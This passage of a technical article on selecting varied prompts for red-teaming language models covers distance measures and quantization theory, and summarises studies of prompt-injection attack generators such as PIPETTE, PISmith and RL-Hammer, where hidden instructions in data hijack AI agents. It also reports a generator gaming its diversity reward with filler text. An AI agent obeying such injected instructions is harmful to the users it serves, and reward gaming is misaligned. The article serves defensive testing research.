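Keren and colleagues also report that the mean weighted distance between tasks was up to 124% larger in their benchmark than in the one it extends. That figure comes from the airline domain, where the new sequences are four times as long on average, and longer sequences have more steps that can differ. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the weighted distance improved coverage. A few rules about which differences matter can noticeably change the groups, which is the more useful lesson for red teaming.

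### Distances that use the target's behavior

A tester could also compare two prompts by how the target reacts to them, most simply by measuring the distance between its responses. But refusals tend to look alike, so prompts that the target refuses for different reasons would end up close together. The tester would also have to run the target on the whole pool, which selection is meant to avoid. A model that takes less compute to run could supply the responses instead, provided that it fails on the same prompts as the target.

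A model's internal activations may differ even when its refusals don't. Comparing activations requires the model's weights, which its developer has but most outside testers don't. The distances also change with every new version of the model. Activations don't always reflect what decides the outcome, either. In the experiment by Klerings and colleagues, they indicated harm about equally well in every grammatical form, although some forms worked far more often than others.

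*PersonaTeaming* (2025), an earlier paper on the same method, combines embeddings with test results. It takes the embedding of a successful prompt and subtracts that of the nearest unsuccessful one. If the two prompts share a topic, the subtraction removes most of the topic and leaves the change that made the attack work.

For example, say the first coordinate of an embedding represents topic and the second represents strategy. Two successful attacks are at (5, 1) and (9, 1), and their nearest failures are at (5, 0) and (9, 0). The attacks are 4 apart, but subtracting its nearest failure from each attack gives (0, 1) both times, so the distance between the differences is zero.

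Real embeddings don't separate this neatly. The result also depends on which failures are in the pool, and the method can't place a prompt that hasn't succeeded yet. That makes the method better suited to sorting failures after a test than to choosing prompts before one.

### Strategy labels

The most direct approach is to label each prompt's strategy. Wang and colleagues label attacks by risk category and attack style. A safety classifier assigns the category. They knew of no specialized model for style, so they used general language models to judge it. They also note that it is usually easier to carry an attack style over to a new risk category, which supports treating strategy and topic as separate directions.

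The obvious way to define distance using labels is to set it to 0 if two prompts have the same label and 1 if they don't. The error $e_1$ is then the total probability of the labels that have no selected prompt. An optimal set takes one prompt from each of the *n* most common labels, so quantization is no better than a quota. If a judge instead gives each prompt a probability for every style, the distance is more graded, because a prompt can lie between two styles.

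If the list of strategy labels is fixed, the judge has to assign one of the old labels to any attack that uses a new strategy. The test set may then leave the attack out because that label already has a prompt. To avoid this, the tester has to derive the list from the attacks and update it as new attacks appear.

### When attackers optimize the wrong distance

*PIPETTE*, the November 2026 study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, shows what can happen when a measure of variety rewards new wording. The researchers tested AI agents that read data containing an attacker's hidden instructions, to learn whether an attack generator that finds more successful attacks also provides better training data for the agent.

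The researchers compared two published generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both learn from which of their attacks succeed. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 training tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained separate copies of the model on each generator's collection of attacks and tested them with three attack methods not used in training. One method used prewritten attacks, and the other two could revise an attack around 250 times per task.

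The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. The strongest of the three methods hijacked it on 19 of 40 test tasks, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model imitates correct behavior instead of learning from rewards. They also built their own generator, PIPETTE. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the strongest method hijacked each retrained model.

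| Model and training method | RL-Hammer attacks | PISmith attacks | PIPETTE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith supplied the larger collection in every case, but its attacks led to the weaker model in three of the four set-ups. This evidence is only suggestive. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the main result is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. If we treat these as two independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points. Both copies faced the same 40 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might narrow the interval.

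The differences in the other set-ups are only one or two tasks. If PISmith were equally likely to do better or worse in each set-up, it would have a 31% chance of doing worse in at least three of the four. The 40 tasks were unusually hard because the researchers chose ones on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often these agents would fail on ordinary tasks.

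The results for the PIPETTE generator are more convincing. Its attacks gave the lowest count in all four set-ups, which would have a 1 in 81 chance of happening if the ranking of the three generators were random and the set-ups were independent. The set-ups aren't fully independent, since both training methods use the same collections. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself.

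### Why rewards for new wording failed

Both older generators already had some incentive to vary their attacks. RL-Hammer tested rewards for low word overlap and for distance between embeddings, and reported that the generator earned them by changing capital letters and wording or by adding irrelevant text, while it kept using the same strategy. PISmith has a bonus for less predictable word choice, but the bonus shrinks once enough attacks succeed, which weakens the incentive to explore.

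The researchers attribute the embedding reward's failure partly to task details, such as email addresses and account numbers, which can dominate the similarity between two whole attacks. Two attacks with the same strategy may then look far apart because they name different accounts. A generator trained to maximize this distance can increase it by changing the topic or adding filler, without finding a new strategy.

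Unlike a generator, a selection algorithm can't invent filler to exploit the distance. But if the pool contains attacks that a generator wrote to score well on embedding distance, they may be far apart in the embedding even though they share a strategy. Selecting with the same embedding would then keep many of them.

### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE still uses a text embedding, but it embeds a description of how an attack works instead of the attack itself.

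1. A language model reads each successful attack and writes one or more explanations of how it redirects the agent, leaving out details of the particular task.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector.
3. An algorithm finds a dictionary of 32 vectors such that mixtures of a few of them reproduce all the explanations closely. Each entry then gets a name and a description in words.
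4. For a new attack, the same kind of algorithm finds the entries that best reproduce its explanation. A second language model reads the descriptions of the top five and rates how completely they account for the attack. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this rating is the explainability score, ES.
5. The generator earns its usual reward for a successful attack, plus a bonus proportional to 1 − ES. Failed attacks earn no bonus, so the generator gains nothing by writing nonsense.

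A reworded attack should have nearly the same explanation as the original, so the same entries account for it and the bonus is close to zero. The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps so that the generator can't find a single new strategy and collect the bonus for it indefinitely. The dictionary also keeps its old records, so the generator gets little bonus for returning to an earlier strategy.

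The third step is closely related to quantization. If the columns of *X* are the explanation vectors, the columns of *D* are the dictionary entries and *A* contains the amounts of each entry in each mixture, the algorithm minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|X - DA\|^2 + \alpha\,\|A\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reproductions, and the second penalizes the total size of the amounts, which keeps most of them at zero. If each explanation had to use exactly one entry, in an amount of 1, the penalty would be constant and the problem would be k-means. Mixing entries is useful because one attack can combine several strategies.

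The bonus 1 − ES plays a role similar to the distance from a prompt to its nearest selected prompt, but it measures how far an attack is from everything in the dictionary rather than from one other attack. To select prompts from a pool, a tester could skip the dictionary and use the distance between explanations directly. Two attacks would then be close if a language model describes them as working the same way.

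The researchers also used the score to check how much each generator found that was new. They built dictionaries from the attacks found up to successive points in training, then measured how well these accounted for a separate set of prewritten attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer leveled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE reached about 0.60. PISmith's score stagnated or declined after the first two of nine intervals, possibly because the many copies of a few strategies dominated the fit, just as a dense region takes most of the points in an optimal quantizer. PIPETTE reduces this problem by adding a record only if the current dictionary accounts for it poorly.

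These scores somewhat favor PIPETTE, because its generator trained on the same kind of score. The researchers did not check the language model's ratings against human judgment and do not claim that poor coverage of strategies is the only reason for the weaker defenses. The three generators also sampled tasks differently. Still, the coverage scores are consistent with the hijacking counts, and a tester has more reason to trust descriptions of how attacks work than embeddings of their text.

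### What a wrong distance does to the theory

An embedding may be wrong only about scale. Two prompts that are 0.1 apart might behave almost identically in one region and quite differently in another. Boutoille and Pagès extend Zador's theorem to distances that vary over space in this way. Each point *a* has a matrix *S*(*a*), and the squared distance from a nearby *x* to *a* is $(x-a)^\top S(a)\,(x-a)$. If *S* varies continuously and is positive definite, so that every direction counts for something, then under conditions similar to those of the original theorem

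$$\lim_{n\to\infty} n^{1/d} e_{r,n} = C_{r,d}\left(\int \left(\det S(x)^{\frac{r}{2d}}\, h(x)\right)^{\frac{d}{d+r}} dx\right)^{\frac{d+r}{dr}}$$

The error still shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/d}$, but the best places for the points change.

Say that true distances in a small region are *c* times as long as the embedding indicates. Stretching the region by *c* corrects them. The stretched region has $c^d$ times the volume, so the density of *P* there falls to $h/c^d$. By the earlier result, an optimal set places points in proportion to $(h/c^d)^{d/(d+r)}$ per unit of stretched volume. Multiplying by $c^d$ gives the number per unit of original volume, which is proportional to

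$$h^{\frac{d}{d+r}}\; c^{\frac{dr}{d+r}}$$

If true distances are twice as long and *d* = 10, the second factor is $2^{5/3}$, or about 3.2, for *r* = 2 and about 1.9 for *r* = 1. The region's share grows by less than this factor because the total is fixed at *n*. With *r* = 2, a region that would have had 50 of 500 prompts should have about 130.

The mistake increases the error less than one might expect from these numbers. Suppose *P* is uniform and the stretched region has a tenth of its probability. With *d* = 10 and *r* = 2, a tester who trusts the embedding gets an error only 1.3% larger than the optimum, and 14% more prompts would make up the difference.

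The more serious problem is an embedding that gives the same vector to prompts with different strategies. No choice of *S* can fix this, because the distance between those prompts is zero under every *S*. Suppose that at each point of the embedding half the prompts use one strategy and half use another, and that the true distance between strategies is 1. Then half of all prompts are at a true distance of at least 1 from the selected prompt that represents them. The true error therefore stays at or above one half however many prompts the tester selects, even as the measured error falls toward zero.

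### Learning a better distance

A tester could try to learn the right distance from data. *K-means with Learned Metrics* (Groisman, Jonckheere and colleagues, 2026) proves that selection with a learned distance works in the limit if the learned distance converges to the true one. The result covers k-means and its versions for other powers *r* ≥ 1, and it applies when the selection is restricted to points of the space, as it must be for real prompts.

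The main condition is that the learned and true distances differ by less than some $\varepsilon$ for every pair of points, with $\varepsilon$ shrinking to zero. The learned distribution must also converge to the true one, and the spaces must be compact, as any finite pool is. Every optimal selection under the learned distance then gets close to some optimal selection under the true distance. If several selections are optimal under the true distance, the learned distance may lead to only some of them, which doesn't matter to a tester who needs only one.

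The same reasoning gives a bound for a finite pool. Let $\hat\Gamma$ be the best set of *n* prompts under the learned distance and $\Gamma^*$ the best under the true one, and take *r* = 1. If the two distances differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every pair, then the mean distance to the nearest selected prompt differs by at most $\varepsilon$ for every selection. Writing $\hat e_1$ for the error under the learned distance, we have

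$$e_1(\hat\Gamma) \le \hat e_1(\hat\Gamma) + \varepsilon \le \hat e_1(\Gamma^*) + \varepsilon \le e_1(\Gamma^*) + 2\varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the best possible error is 0.3, the tester's selection has a true error of at most 0.4. But the condition covers all pairs, so if the learned distance between just two strategies is 0 when it should be 1, $\varepsilon$ is at least 1 and the bound is useless.

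Groisman and colleagues apply the theorem to several methods that estimate distances from a sample of points, such as Isomap, which estimates distances along a curved surface. The true distances there depend on the shape or density of the data, so a larger sample improves the estimate. But whether two prompts exploit the same weakness is not a property of how their embeddings are distributed. Collecting more prompts or training an embedding on more text doesn't make its distances converge to the ones a tester wants.

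### Testing a distance before using it

A tester can check a candidate distance on labeled examples. The basic test is to compare the distances between prompts that share a strategy with the distances between prompts that share only a topic.

1. Draw a prompt from the pool and label its topic and strategy.
2. Find a second prompt with the same strategy in new words, preferably on another topic.
3. Find a third prompt on the first prompt's topic that uses a different strategy.
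4. Check whether the first prompt is closer to the second than to the third.

The score is the share of cases in which a prompt is closer to one with the same strategy but a different topic than to one with the same topic but a different strategy. A distance unrelated to either topic or strategy would score about 50%, and one that reflects only topic would score close to zero. With 200 independent cases, the margin of error is at most about 7 percentage points. Both distances are measured from the same prompt because a quantizer also compares distances from a single prompt when it assigns that prompt to the nearest selected one.

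The second and third prompts should be similar in length, or the test may partly measure length. Two people should also label the strategies separately. If labeling mistakes reverse the comparison in 10% of cases, even a perfect distance scores only 90%. Frequent disagreement between the two labelers suggests that the strategy labels are too vague to use.

If an embedding scores badly, the tester can try embedding explanations, as PIPETTE does, or subtract each topic's average embedding from the embeddings of the prompts on that topic. Any new distance needs to be tested on fresh examples, because the tester may have tuned it to the old ones.

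A high score on the pair test isn't enough, however. A distance that ignores topic could score 100%, yet it would miss failures that occur on only one topic. The tester should also make the plot described earlier, which shows whether failure rates differ more between prompts that are farther apart. The pair test needs no runs of the target, so it makes sense to use it first to rule out bad distances.

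The right distance depends on which prompts fail for the same reason, but the tester can learn this only by testing, and needs a distance to choose the tests. Strategy labels don't fully solve the problem because they are people's guesses about causes, and two prompts that look like the same trick may exploit different weaknesses.

The distance doesn't have to be right at the start, because a tester can select a first set of prompts with a rough distance, run it, and use the results to improve the distance for the next round. If a patch for one failure also stops another, the distance between the two prompts should shrink. Testers can also compare results across several versions of a model. Two prompts that succeed against the same versions and fail against the same others probably share a cause, and the fraction of versions on which their outcomes differ is a simple distance. PIPETTE improves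 its dictionary in rounds of this kind, but all of them took place against the original model, so they would not reveal a weakness that appears only after retraining.

This reply works best for causes that have already produced failures. The rounds reveal little about a strategy that no test prompt has used, and Groisman and colleagues' condition covers every pair, including pairs the tester has never run. If the first distance between a rare strategy and a common one is close to zero, the tester may keep choosing the common one in later rounds and never find the mistake. Drawing part of each round at random from the pool gives every prompt some chance of being chosen, whatever the distance.

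## Choosing between average and worst-case coverage

After choosing a reference distribution and a distance, a tester still has to decide how to compare possible selections of prompts. A pool of 10,000 prompts gives 10,000 distances, one from each prompt to its nearest selected prompt, and the tester has to reduce them to a single number to minimize. The usual choices are the mean distance, the mean squared distance and the largest distance, and these can lead to very different test sets.

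### Mean, mean square and maximum

The case *r* = 1 minimizes the mean distance. When the selected points must come from the pool, this is the k-medoids problem. In the best solution, each selected prompt is the medoid of its cell, since otherwise replacing it with the medoid would reduce the total distance.

Work on data selection often uses a criterion called facility location, after the problem of where to build warehouses. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, apply it to shortening benchmarks. Each prompt *i* is a client, its most similar selected prompt is the facility that serves it, and the aim is to maximize the total similarity

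$$F(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \in S} s_{ij}$$

Suppose the similarity is a constant minus the distance, $s_{ij} = C - d_{ij}$. The most similar selected prompt is then the nearest one, and

$$F(S) = NC - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j \in S} d_{ij}$$

*NC* is the same for every selection, so the selection with the largest *F* has the smallest mean distance. Facility location with this similarity is therefore the k-medoids problem. *Distributed Submodular Maximization* (2014) makes the same conversion by adding a "phantom" item that is farther from every real item than any two real items are from each other.

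Using a different similarity measure changes the problem. Yao and colleagues use cosine similarity and set negative values to zero. For embeddings of length 1, their objective would be equivalent to minimizing the mean squared distance if negative values were kept.

The mean squared distance, *r* = 2, is the k-means criterion. Squaring gives distant prompts more influence. If a cell holds five prompts at 0, 0, 0, 2 and 5, a prompt at 0 has the smallest total distance to the others (7, against 9 for the prompt at 2), but the prompt at 2 has the smallest total squared distance (21, against 29 for a prompt at 0).

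The largest distance is the covering radius, and minimizing it is the k-center problem. *Asymptotic quantization on Riemannian manifolds via covering growth estimates* (2024) describes the covering radius as the quantization error of infinite order. The reason is easy to see in a pool of *N* equally likely prompts. If the largest distance is $\rho$, the mean of the *r*-th powers is at most $\rho^r$. It is at least $\rho^r/N$, because the farthest prompt alone contributes that much. Taking roots gives

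$$\rho\, N^{-1/r} \le e_r \le \rho$$

As *r* grows, $N^{-1/r}$ approaches 1 and $e_r$ approaches $\rho$. *Asymptotics of Constrained Quantization for Compactly Supported Measures* (2025) proves the same limit for distributions confined to a bounded region. But the guarantee improves slowly. With 10,000 prompts, *r* must be at least 14 for these bounds to guarantee that $e_r$ is within a factor of two of the covering radius, and at least 97 to guarantee that it is within 10%. *Covering of high-dimensional sets* (2022) still recommends thinking of $e_r$ with a large *r* as a smoothed covering radius, because $e_r$ is easier to minimize numerically.

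Even a small increase in *r* moves points outward. In *Asymptotics of the maximal radius of an L^r-optimal sequence of quantizers*, Pagès and Sagna (2012) studied how far the outermost point of an optimal set lies from the center. For an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$, this distance is close to $(r+1)\log n/\lambda$ when *n* is large. The largest of *n* random draws is close to $\log n/\lambda$, so the optimal set reaches about twice as far into the tail as the random draws when *r* = 1, and three times as far when *r* = 2. The effect is weaker in higher dimensions. When the density in *d* dimensions falls exponentially with distance from the center, their bounds are proportional to $1 + r/d$, which rises by only 9% between *r* = 1 and *r* = 2 if *d* = 10.

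### One pool, three selections

The differences are much larger in a pool with clumps. Suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts contains 9,000 rewordings of one attack, three groups of 300 rewordings each and ten groups of 10. Prompts in different groups are 1 apart. If a group has one selected prompt, at its medoid, the mean distance from the group's prompts to it is 0.1 and the mean squared distance is 0.01. With *m* selected prompts in the group, these means fall as $m^{-1/10}$ and $m^{-1/5}$, the rates for ten dimensions.

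The tester can keep ten prompts. A random choice takes about nine from the big group and one from the rest, and has only a 1% chance of including a prompt from any particular group of 10.

For the other criteria, we can calculate how much each additional prompt reduces the total distance or total squared distance over the whole pool. The first prompt goes to the big group, and the table shows the reductions from further prompts.

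| Next prompt | Saving in total distance | Saving in total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| First from a group of 300 | 270 | 297 |
| Second from the big group | 60.3 | 11.7 |
| Third from the big group | 33.4 | 6.1 |
| Fourth from the big group | 22.9 | 4.0 |
| Fifth from the big group | 17.3 | 3.0 |
| Sixth from the big group | 13.8 | 2.3 |
| Seventh from the big group | 11.5 | 1.9 |
| Eighth from the big group | 9.8 | 1.6 |
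| First from a group of 10 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Second from a group of 300 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Each additional prompt from a group saves less than the one before, so choosing the prompt with the largest remaining saving each time gives the best selection. For the mean distance, the next three picks are one prompt from each group of 300, which leaves six places. The second to seventh prompts from the big group save at least 11.5 each, while a prompt from a group of 10 saves only 9.0, so all six places go to the big group. The final selection has seven rewordings of the same attack, one prompt from each middle group and none from the small groups.

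A second prompt from the big group reduces the mean squared distance by 11.7, slightly more than the 9.9 from a first prompt in a small group. A third prompt from the big group would reduce it by only 6.1, so the last five prompts come from small groups. In total, the big group gets two prompts, the middle groups three and the small groups five.

A prompt from a small group shortens 10 distances by 0.9 each, for a total of 9. A second prompt from the big group shortens 9,000 distances by less than 0.01 each, but the total reduction is larger. Squaring the distances makes the short ones inside groups count for much less. If we extend the same scaling to *r* = 3, a second prompt from the big group reduces the total by 1.7, while a prompt from a small group reduces it by 10, so the ten prompts come from ten different groups, including the four largest.

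The largest distance doesn't help the tester choose ten prompts here. The pool has 14 groups, so any ten prompts miss at least four of them, and the covering radius is always 1. By this criterion, ten rewordings of one attack are as good as ten different attacks. Farthest-first selection, the usual algorithm for minimizing the largest distance (the k-center problem), still picks prompts from ten different groups. It starts with any prompt and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already selected, which is always in a group with no selected prompt.

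| Method | From the group of 9,000 | From the three groups of 300 | From the ten groups of 10 | Groups reached | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.15 or more |
| Mean distance | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.093 |
| Mean squared distance | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 0.098 |
| Farthest-first | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0.104 |

The last row assumes that the ten groups include the four largest, but farthest-first selection does not depend on group size. If it picked the ten smallest groups, the mean distance would be 0.99.

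Minimizing an average error reduces repetition but doesn't prevent it, because when a clump is large enough, adding another near-copy from it lowers the average more than adding a prompt from a small group that hasn't been covered. To reach all 14 groups, a tester needs 21 prompts when minimizing the mean distance, 15 when minimizing the mean squared distance, and 14 with farthest-first selection. A random sample would need about 2,060 prompts to miss only one of the small groups on average.

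A memory-saving step can bring the repetition back. Yao and colleagues keep only each prompt's *t* largest similarities and set the rest to zero, with *t* equal to $\alpha N/n$ for a tuned constant $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, *t* would be 1,000 in the clumped pool. Each selected prompt could then represent only about 1,000 of the 9,000 rewordings, and a second one would add nearly as much as the first. If their neighborhoods overlapped only as much as chance predicts, even the tenth prompt from the big group would add about 310, more than the 270 from a middle group, so all ten prompts would come from the big group. This result is less strange given that Yao and colleagues average the results for each benchmark without weights, since an unweighted average needs points distributed like *P*.

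### Why farthest-first selection works

Farthest-first selection guarantees that the selected prompts are far apart, which no average criterion does. Wilson (2026), in *Approximating k-Center via Farthest-First on δ-Covers*, gives a version of the proof and credits the result to Teofilo Gonzalez's 1985 work. To prove the guarantee, let $\rho$ be the covering radius of the *n* selected prompts, and let *x* be a prompt at distance $\rho$ from the nearest of them.

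1. At every step, *x* was available and was at least $\rho$ from all the prompts selected so far. The algorithm chose the farthest prompt instead, so its choice was also at least $\rho$ from all earlier ones. Any two selected prompts are therefore at least $\rho$ apart.
2. Together with *x*, this makes *n* + 1 prompts, each at least $\rho$ from all the others.
3. Now take the best possible selection of *n* prompts, with covering radius $\rho^*$. It has only *n* cells, so two of the *n* + 1 prompts, *u* and *v*, share a nearest prompt *c*. By the triangle inequality, $\rho \le |u-v| \le |u-c| + |c-v| \le 2\rho^*$.

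The algorithm's covering radius is at most twice the best possible. Wilson shows that the factor of two can't be improved. If the pool is 0, 1 and 2 and the tester wants one prompt, the best choice is 1, with a covering radius of 1, but the algorithm may start at 0, which gives a covering radius of 2. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) use the algorithm to choose representative images in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, and they note that the starting point matters in practice too. A tester can run the algorithm from several starting prompts and keep the set with the smallest covering radius.

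The tester can also use the distance from each new prompt to the earlier ones to count the separate groups in the pool, without any labels. In the clumped pool, each of the first 14 prompts is 1 away from the earlier ones, and the fifteenth is much closer. This sudden drop indicates that the pool contains 14 groups.

The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to cosine distance, which can violate the triangle inequality used in step 3. For that reason, *Whispering Wisely* (2026), which uses the algorithm to choose speech recordings, doesn't claim the factor of two. But for embeddings of length 1, cosine and straight-line distance rank prompts in the same order, so the algorithm selects the same prompts with either, given the same starting point and tie-breaking rule. Cosine distance is then proportional to the square of straight-line distance, so the factor of two becomes a factor of four.

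Wilson's own contribution helps with pools that contain many near-copies. The tester first goes through the pool once and keeps a prompt only if it is farther than $\delta$ from every prompt kept so far. Farthest-first selection on this shorter list gives a covering radius of at most $2\rho^* + \delta$ for the whole pool. On two datasets with one million and five million points, about 2% of the points survived, selection became about 50 times faster, and the covering radius grew by 3% to 11%. The speedup does not count the time needed to make the shorter list, which Wilson did with a simple scan.

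A small covering radius ensures that the test set hits every failing region that contains a large enough ball. But the algorithm uses only the prompts in the pool, so a radius of 0.2 over the pool does not guarantee coverage of kinds of prompt that the pool lacks.

### The price of chasing distant prompts

The prompt farthest from everything else may be a new attack, or it may be gibberish, a truncated sentence or a misfiled request. Farthest-first selection can't distinguish between these cases. *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* (2026) gives this tendency to select outliers as a reason to restrict which points the algorithm may choose. Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, likewise warn that k-center selection often picks isolated examples, and present facility location as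 a remedy.

Adding twenty lines of gibberish to the clumped pool shows how much the criterion matters. Each line is at distance 1.2 from everything else, including the other gibberish. Farthest-first selection then chooses gibberish for at least nine of its ten prompts. Under the mean distance, choosing a line of gibberish reduces the total distance by only 1.2, because the line represents only itself, and the first such line is chosen 68th. Under the mean squared distance, the total squared distance falls by 1.44, and the first line is chosen 22nd.

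Average criteria are therefore more resistant to outliers, but not immune. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) found that facility location picks the noisiest examples when it selects from small batches of training data. Selecting an outlier improves coverage because the outlier then represents itself, and a small batch has few other examples to outweigh that gain. The paper proposes ignoring each item's similarity to itself, so that items are selected only for how well they represent others. In red teaming, this would remove the gibberish, but also any new attack that appears only once in the pool.

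The alternative is to clean the pool first. *CaliMem* (2026) describes an AI agent that selected training data about variants of a protein. Selecting for coverage alone did worse than choosing at random, because many of the variants it chose had unreliable measurements. After the agent removed the 25% of variants that a model predicted worst, coverage selection improved the results. Removing only 15% worked less well, so a few remaining bad items can make the results much worse. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey, also recommends treating outlier removal as an essential part of selection.

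Testers sometimes want outliers. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 410,000 scenarios that force a model to trade one value against another, such as following instructions against giving honest advice. After discarding refusals and incomplete generations, they removed duplicates using the k-center criterion, which they chose over k-means and facility location because it keeps scenarios unlike all the others. They also weighted distances by how strongly 12 models disagreed about a scenario, so an unusual scenario on which all the models agreed was less likely to be selected.

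Zhang and colleagues describe their aim as maximizing the smallest distance between any two selected scenarios. This differs slightly from the k-center problem, but farthest-first selection is within a factor of two of optimal for both. Suppose the last prompt it adds is at distance *s* from the nearest of the other *n* − 1. Those *n* − 1 prompts then have covering radius *s*, and *s* is also the smallest distance between any two selected prompts. Any other set of *n* prompts includes two with the same nearest prompt among the *n* − 1, and these two are at most 2*s* apart.

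### Volume and proportion

A determinantal point process (DPP) is more likely to select varied sets of prompts. It selects a set *S* at random, with probability proportional to the determinant of the matrix of inner products between the embeddings of the prompts in *S*. This determinant is the squared volume of the box that the embeddings span, which is small if any two of them point in nearly the same direction.

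For two embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity *c*, the determinant is $1 - c^2$. It is 0.75 for two prompts at distance 1 and about 0.01 for two at distance 0.1. Suppose a tester picks two prompts from the clumped pool, where any two prompts in the same group are 0.1 apart. The tester gets both from the big group 81% of the time with uniform random choice and 5% of the time with a DPP.

Some selection methods look for the set with the largest determinant instead of drawing one at random. Arabelly and colleagues observe that this tends to pick prompts on the boundary of the pool. That is expected, since the determinant depends only on the selected prompts and not on how well they represent the rest. With plain inner products, the determinant is zero for any set with more prompts than the embedding has coordinates, so larger selections need a different kernel (measure of similarity).

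Kernel discrepancy, also called maximum mean discrepancy, compares the selected prompts with the pool as two distributions. It is the largest difference between their averages over a class of smooth functions that the kernel defines. One version leads to support points, the subject of *Support points* (2016). These are *n* equally weighted points that minimize the energy distance to *P*. If *X* and *X′* are independent draws from *P*, and *Z* and *Z′* are independent draws from the selected points, the energy distance is

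$$2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Z| - \mathbb{E}|X-X'| - \mathbb{E}|Z-Z'|$$

The first term pulls the selected points toward the data, and the last pushes them apart, as *Statistical Undersampling with Mutual Information and Support Points* (2024) explains. *Unconstrained support points can leave a convex support* (2026) notes that the energy distance is proportional to a squared kernel discrepancy and shows that the best points can lie outside the region the data span. A tester can instead use the real item nearest to each support point, as *Sample selection from a given dataset to validate machine learning models* (2021) does.

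Support points may sound like a cure for repetition, because they repel each other. In the clumped pool they are not. Let $p_g$ be group *g*'s share of the pool and $q_g$ its share of the selected prompts. If we ignore the short distances inside groups, the energy distance simplifies to

$$\sum_g (p_g - q_g)^2$$

which is smallest when the selection has the same proportions as the pool. With ten prompts, the best choice is nine from the big group and one from a middle group. Support points therefore give about the same counts as a random sample, with less variation from one sample to the next. The repulsion spreads the nine rewordings out inside their group.

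### Cells drawn by hand

A tester can also fix the cells in advance and leave only the choice within each cell to an algorithm. Quality-diversity search does this by dividing the possibilities into a grid and keeping the best solution found so far in each cell. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a search maximizing only a harmfulness score may keep returning to one effective family of attacks, whereas a grid keeps only one attack per cell.

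*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known example. It uses a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, for 100 cells. The search picks a cell, favoring those whose existing prompts are weak, and then generates a new prompt for it. If a language model judges that the new prompt draws a more harmful response than the cell's current prompt, the new prompt replaces it. Wang and colleagues use a similar grid, but they train several attackers and assign each of them some of the styles, so that no single attacker has to cover the whole grid.

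The grid uses cells defined by people instead of Voronoi cells, and keeps the most effective attack in each cell instead of the medoid. Rewordings can't dominate the selection if they all fall into one cell. But if the grid's designers treat ten rare attacks as a single style, only one of them is kept. Samvelyan and colleagues report that about 92% of the prompts in the final grid succeeded against two Llama models. Because each of these prompts was selected for beating many others in its cell, this figure does not estimate a failure rate over any reference distribution.

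A severe weakness can remain even when coverage, measured by the share of cells filled, is high. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) examines this problem in a search for ways to fool models that score the steps of a chain of reasoning. After a tester finds and repairs the weaknesses in most cells, if the remaining weakness in each repaired cell is at most $\varepsilon$, the share of cells with a larger weakness is at most the share not yet repaired. The worst unrepaired cell can still be as bad as before. In a simulated grid of 576 cells, repairing 96% of them left a weakness 62% as severe as the worst original one.

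Shihab and Afrin bound the worst case by assuming that severity is Lipschitz with constant *L*. If severity is at most $\varepsilon$ on every tested example, it is then at most $\varepsilon + L\rho$ everywhere, where $\rho$ is the covering radius of the tested examples. The number of filled cells doesn't determine this radius, because two attacks in the same cell may differ greatly. The strongest attack found in a cell may also be far weaker than the strongest one that exists there.

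### Matching the criterion to the job

The mean distance with cell weights is the natural choice for estimating a failure rate, since $e_1$ appears directly in the rate bound. Minimizing it selects seven rewordings from the big group, which makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the target fails on 30% of those 9,000 rewordings, in no particular pattern. If the tester uses one prompt from the group, it must carry a weight of 0.9, and the estimate has a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points. Seven prompts that share this weight equally reduce the standard deviation to about 16 points. If the tester wants to report an unweighted share of failures, support points or a plain random sample are better, because their proportions match the pool's.

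Farthest-first selection from a cleaned pool is best for discovery. If the target fails on only one of the ten small groups, and each group is equally likely, the farthest-first set in the table finds the failure 60% of the time. The set for the mean squared distance finds it 50% of the time, the random set finds it about 1% of the time, and the set for the mean distance never finds it. When cleaning is unreliable, *r* = 3 is a good compromise. It chooses ten different groups in this pool, and the twenty lines of gibberish don't displace any of them. A hand-made grid is useful when the tester already knows which strategies and harms to cover and has the resources to search for attacks in each cell.

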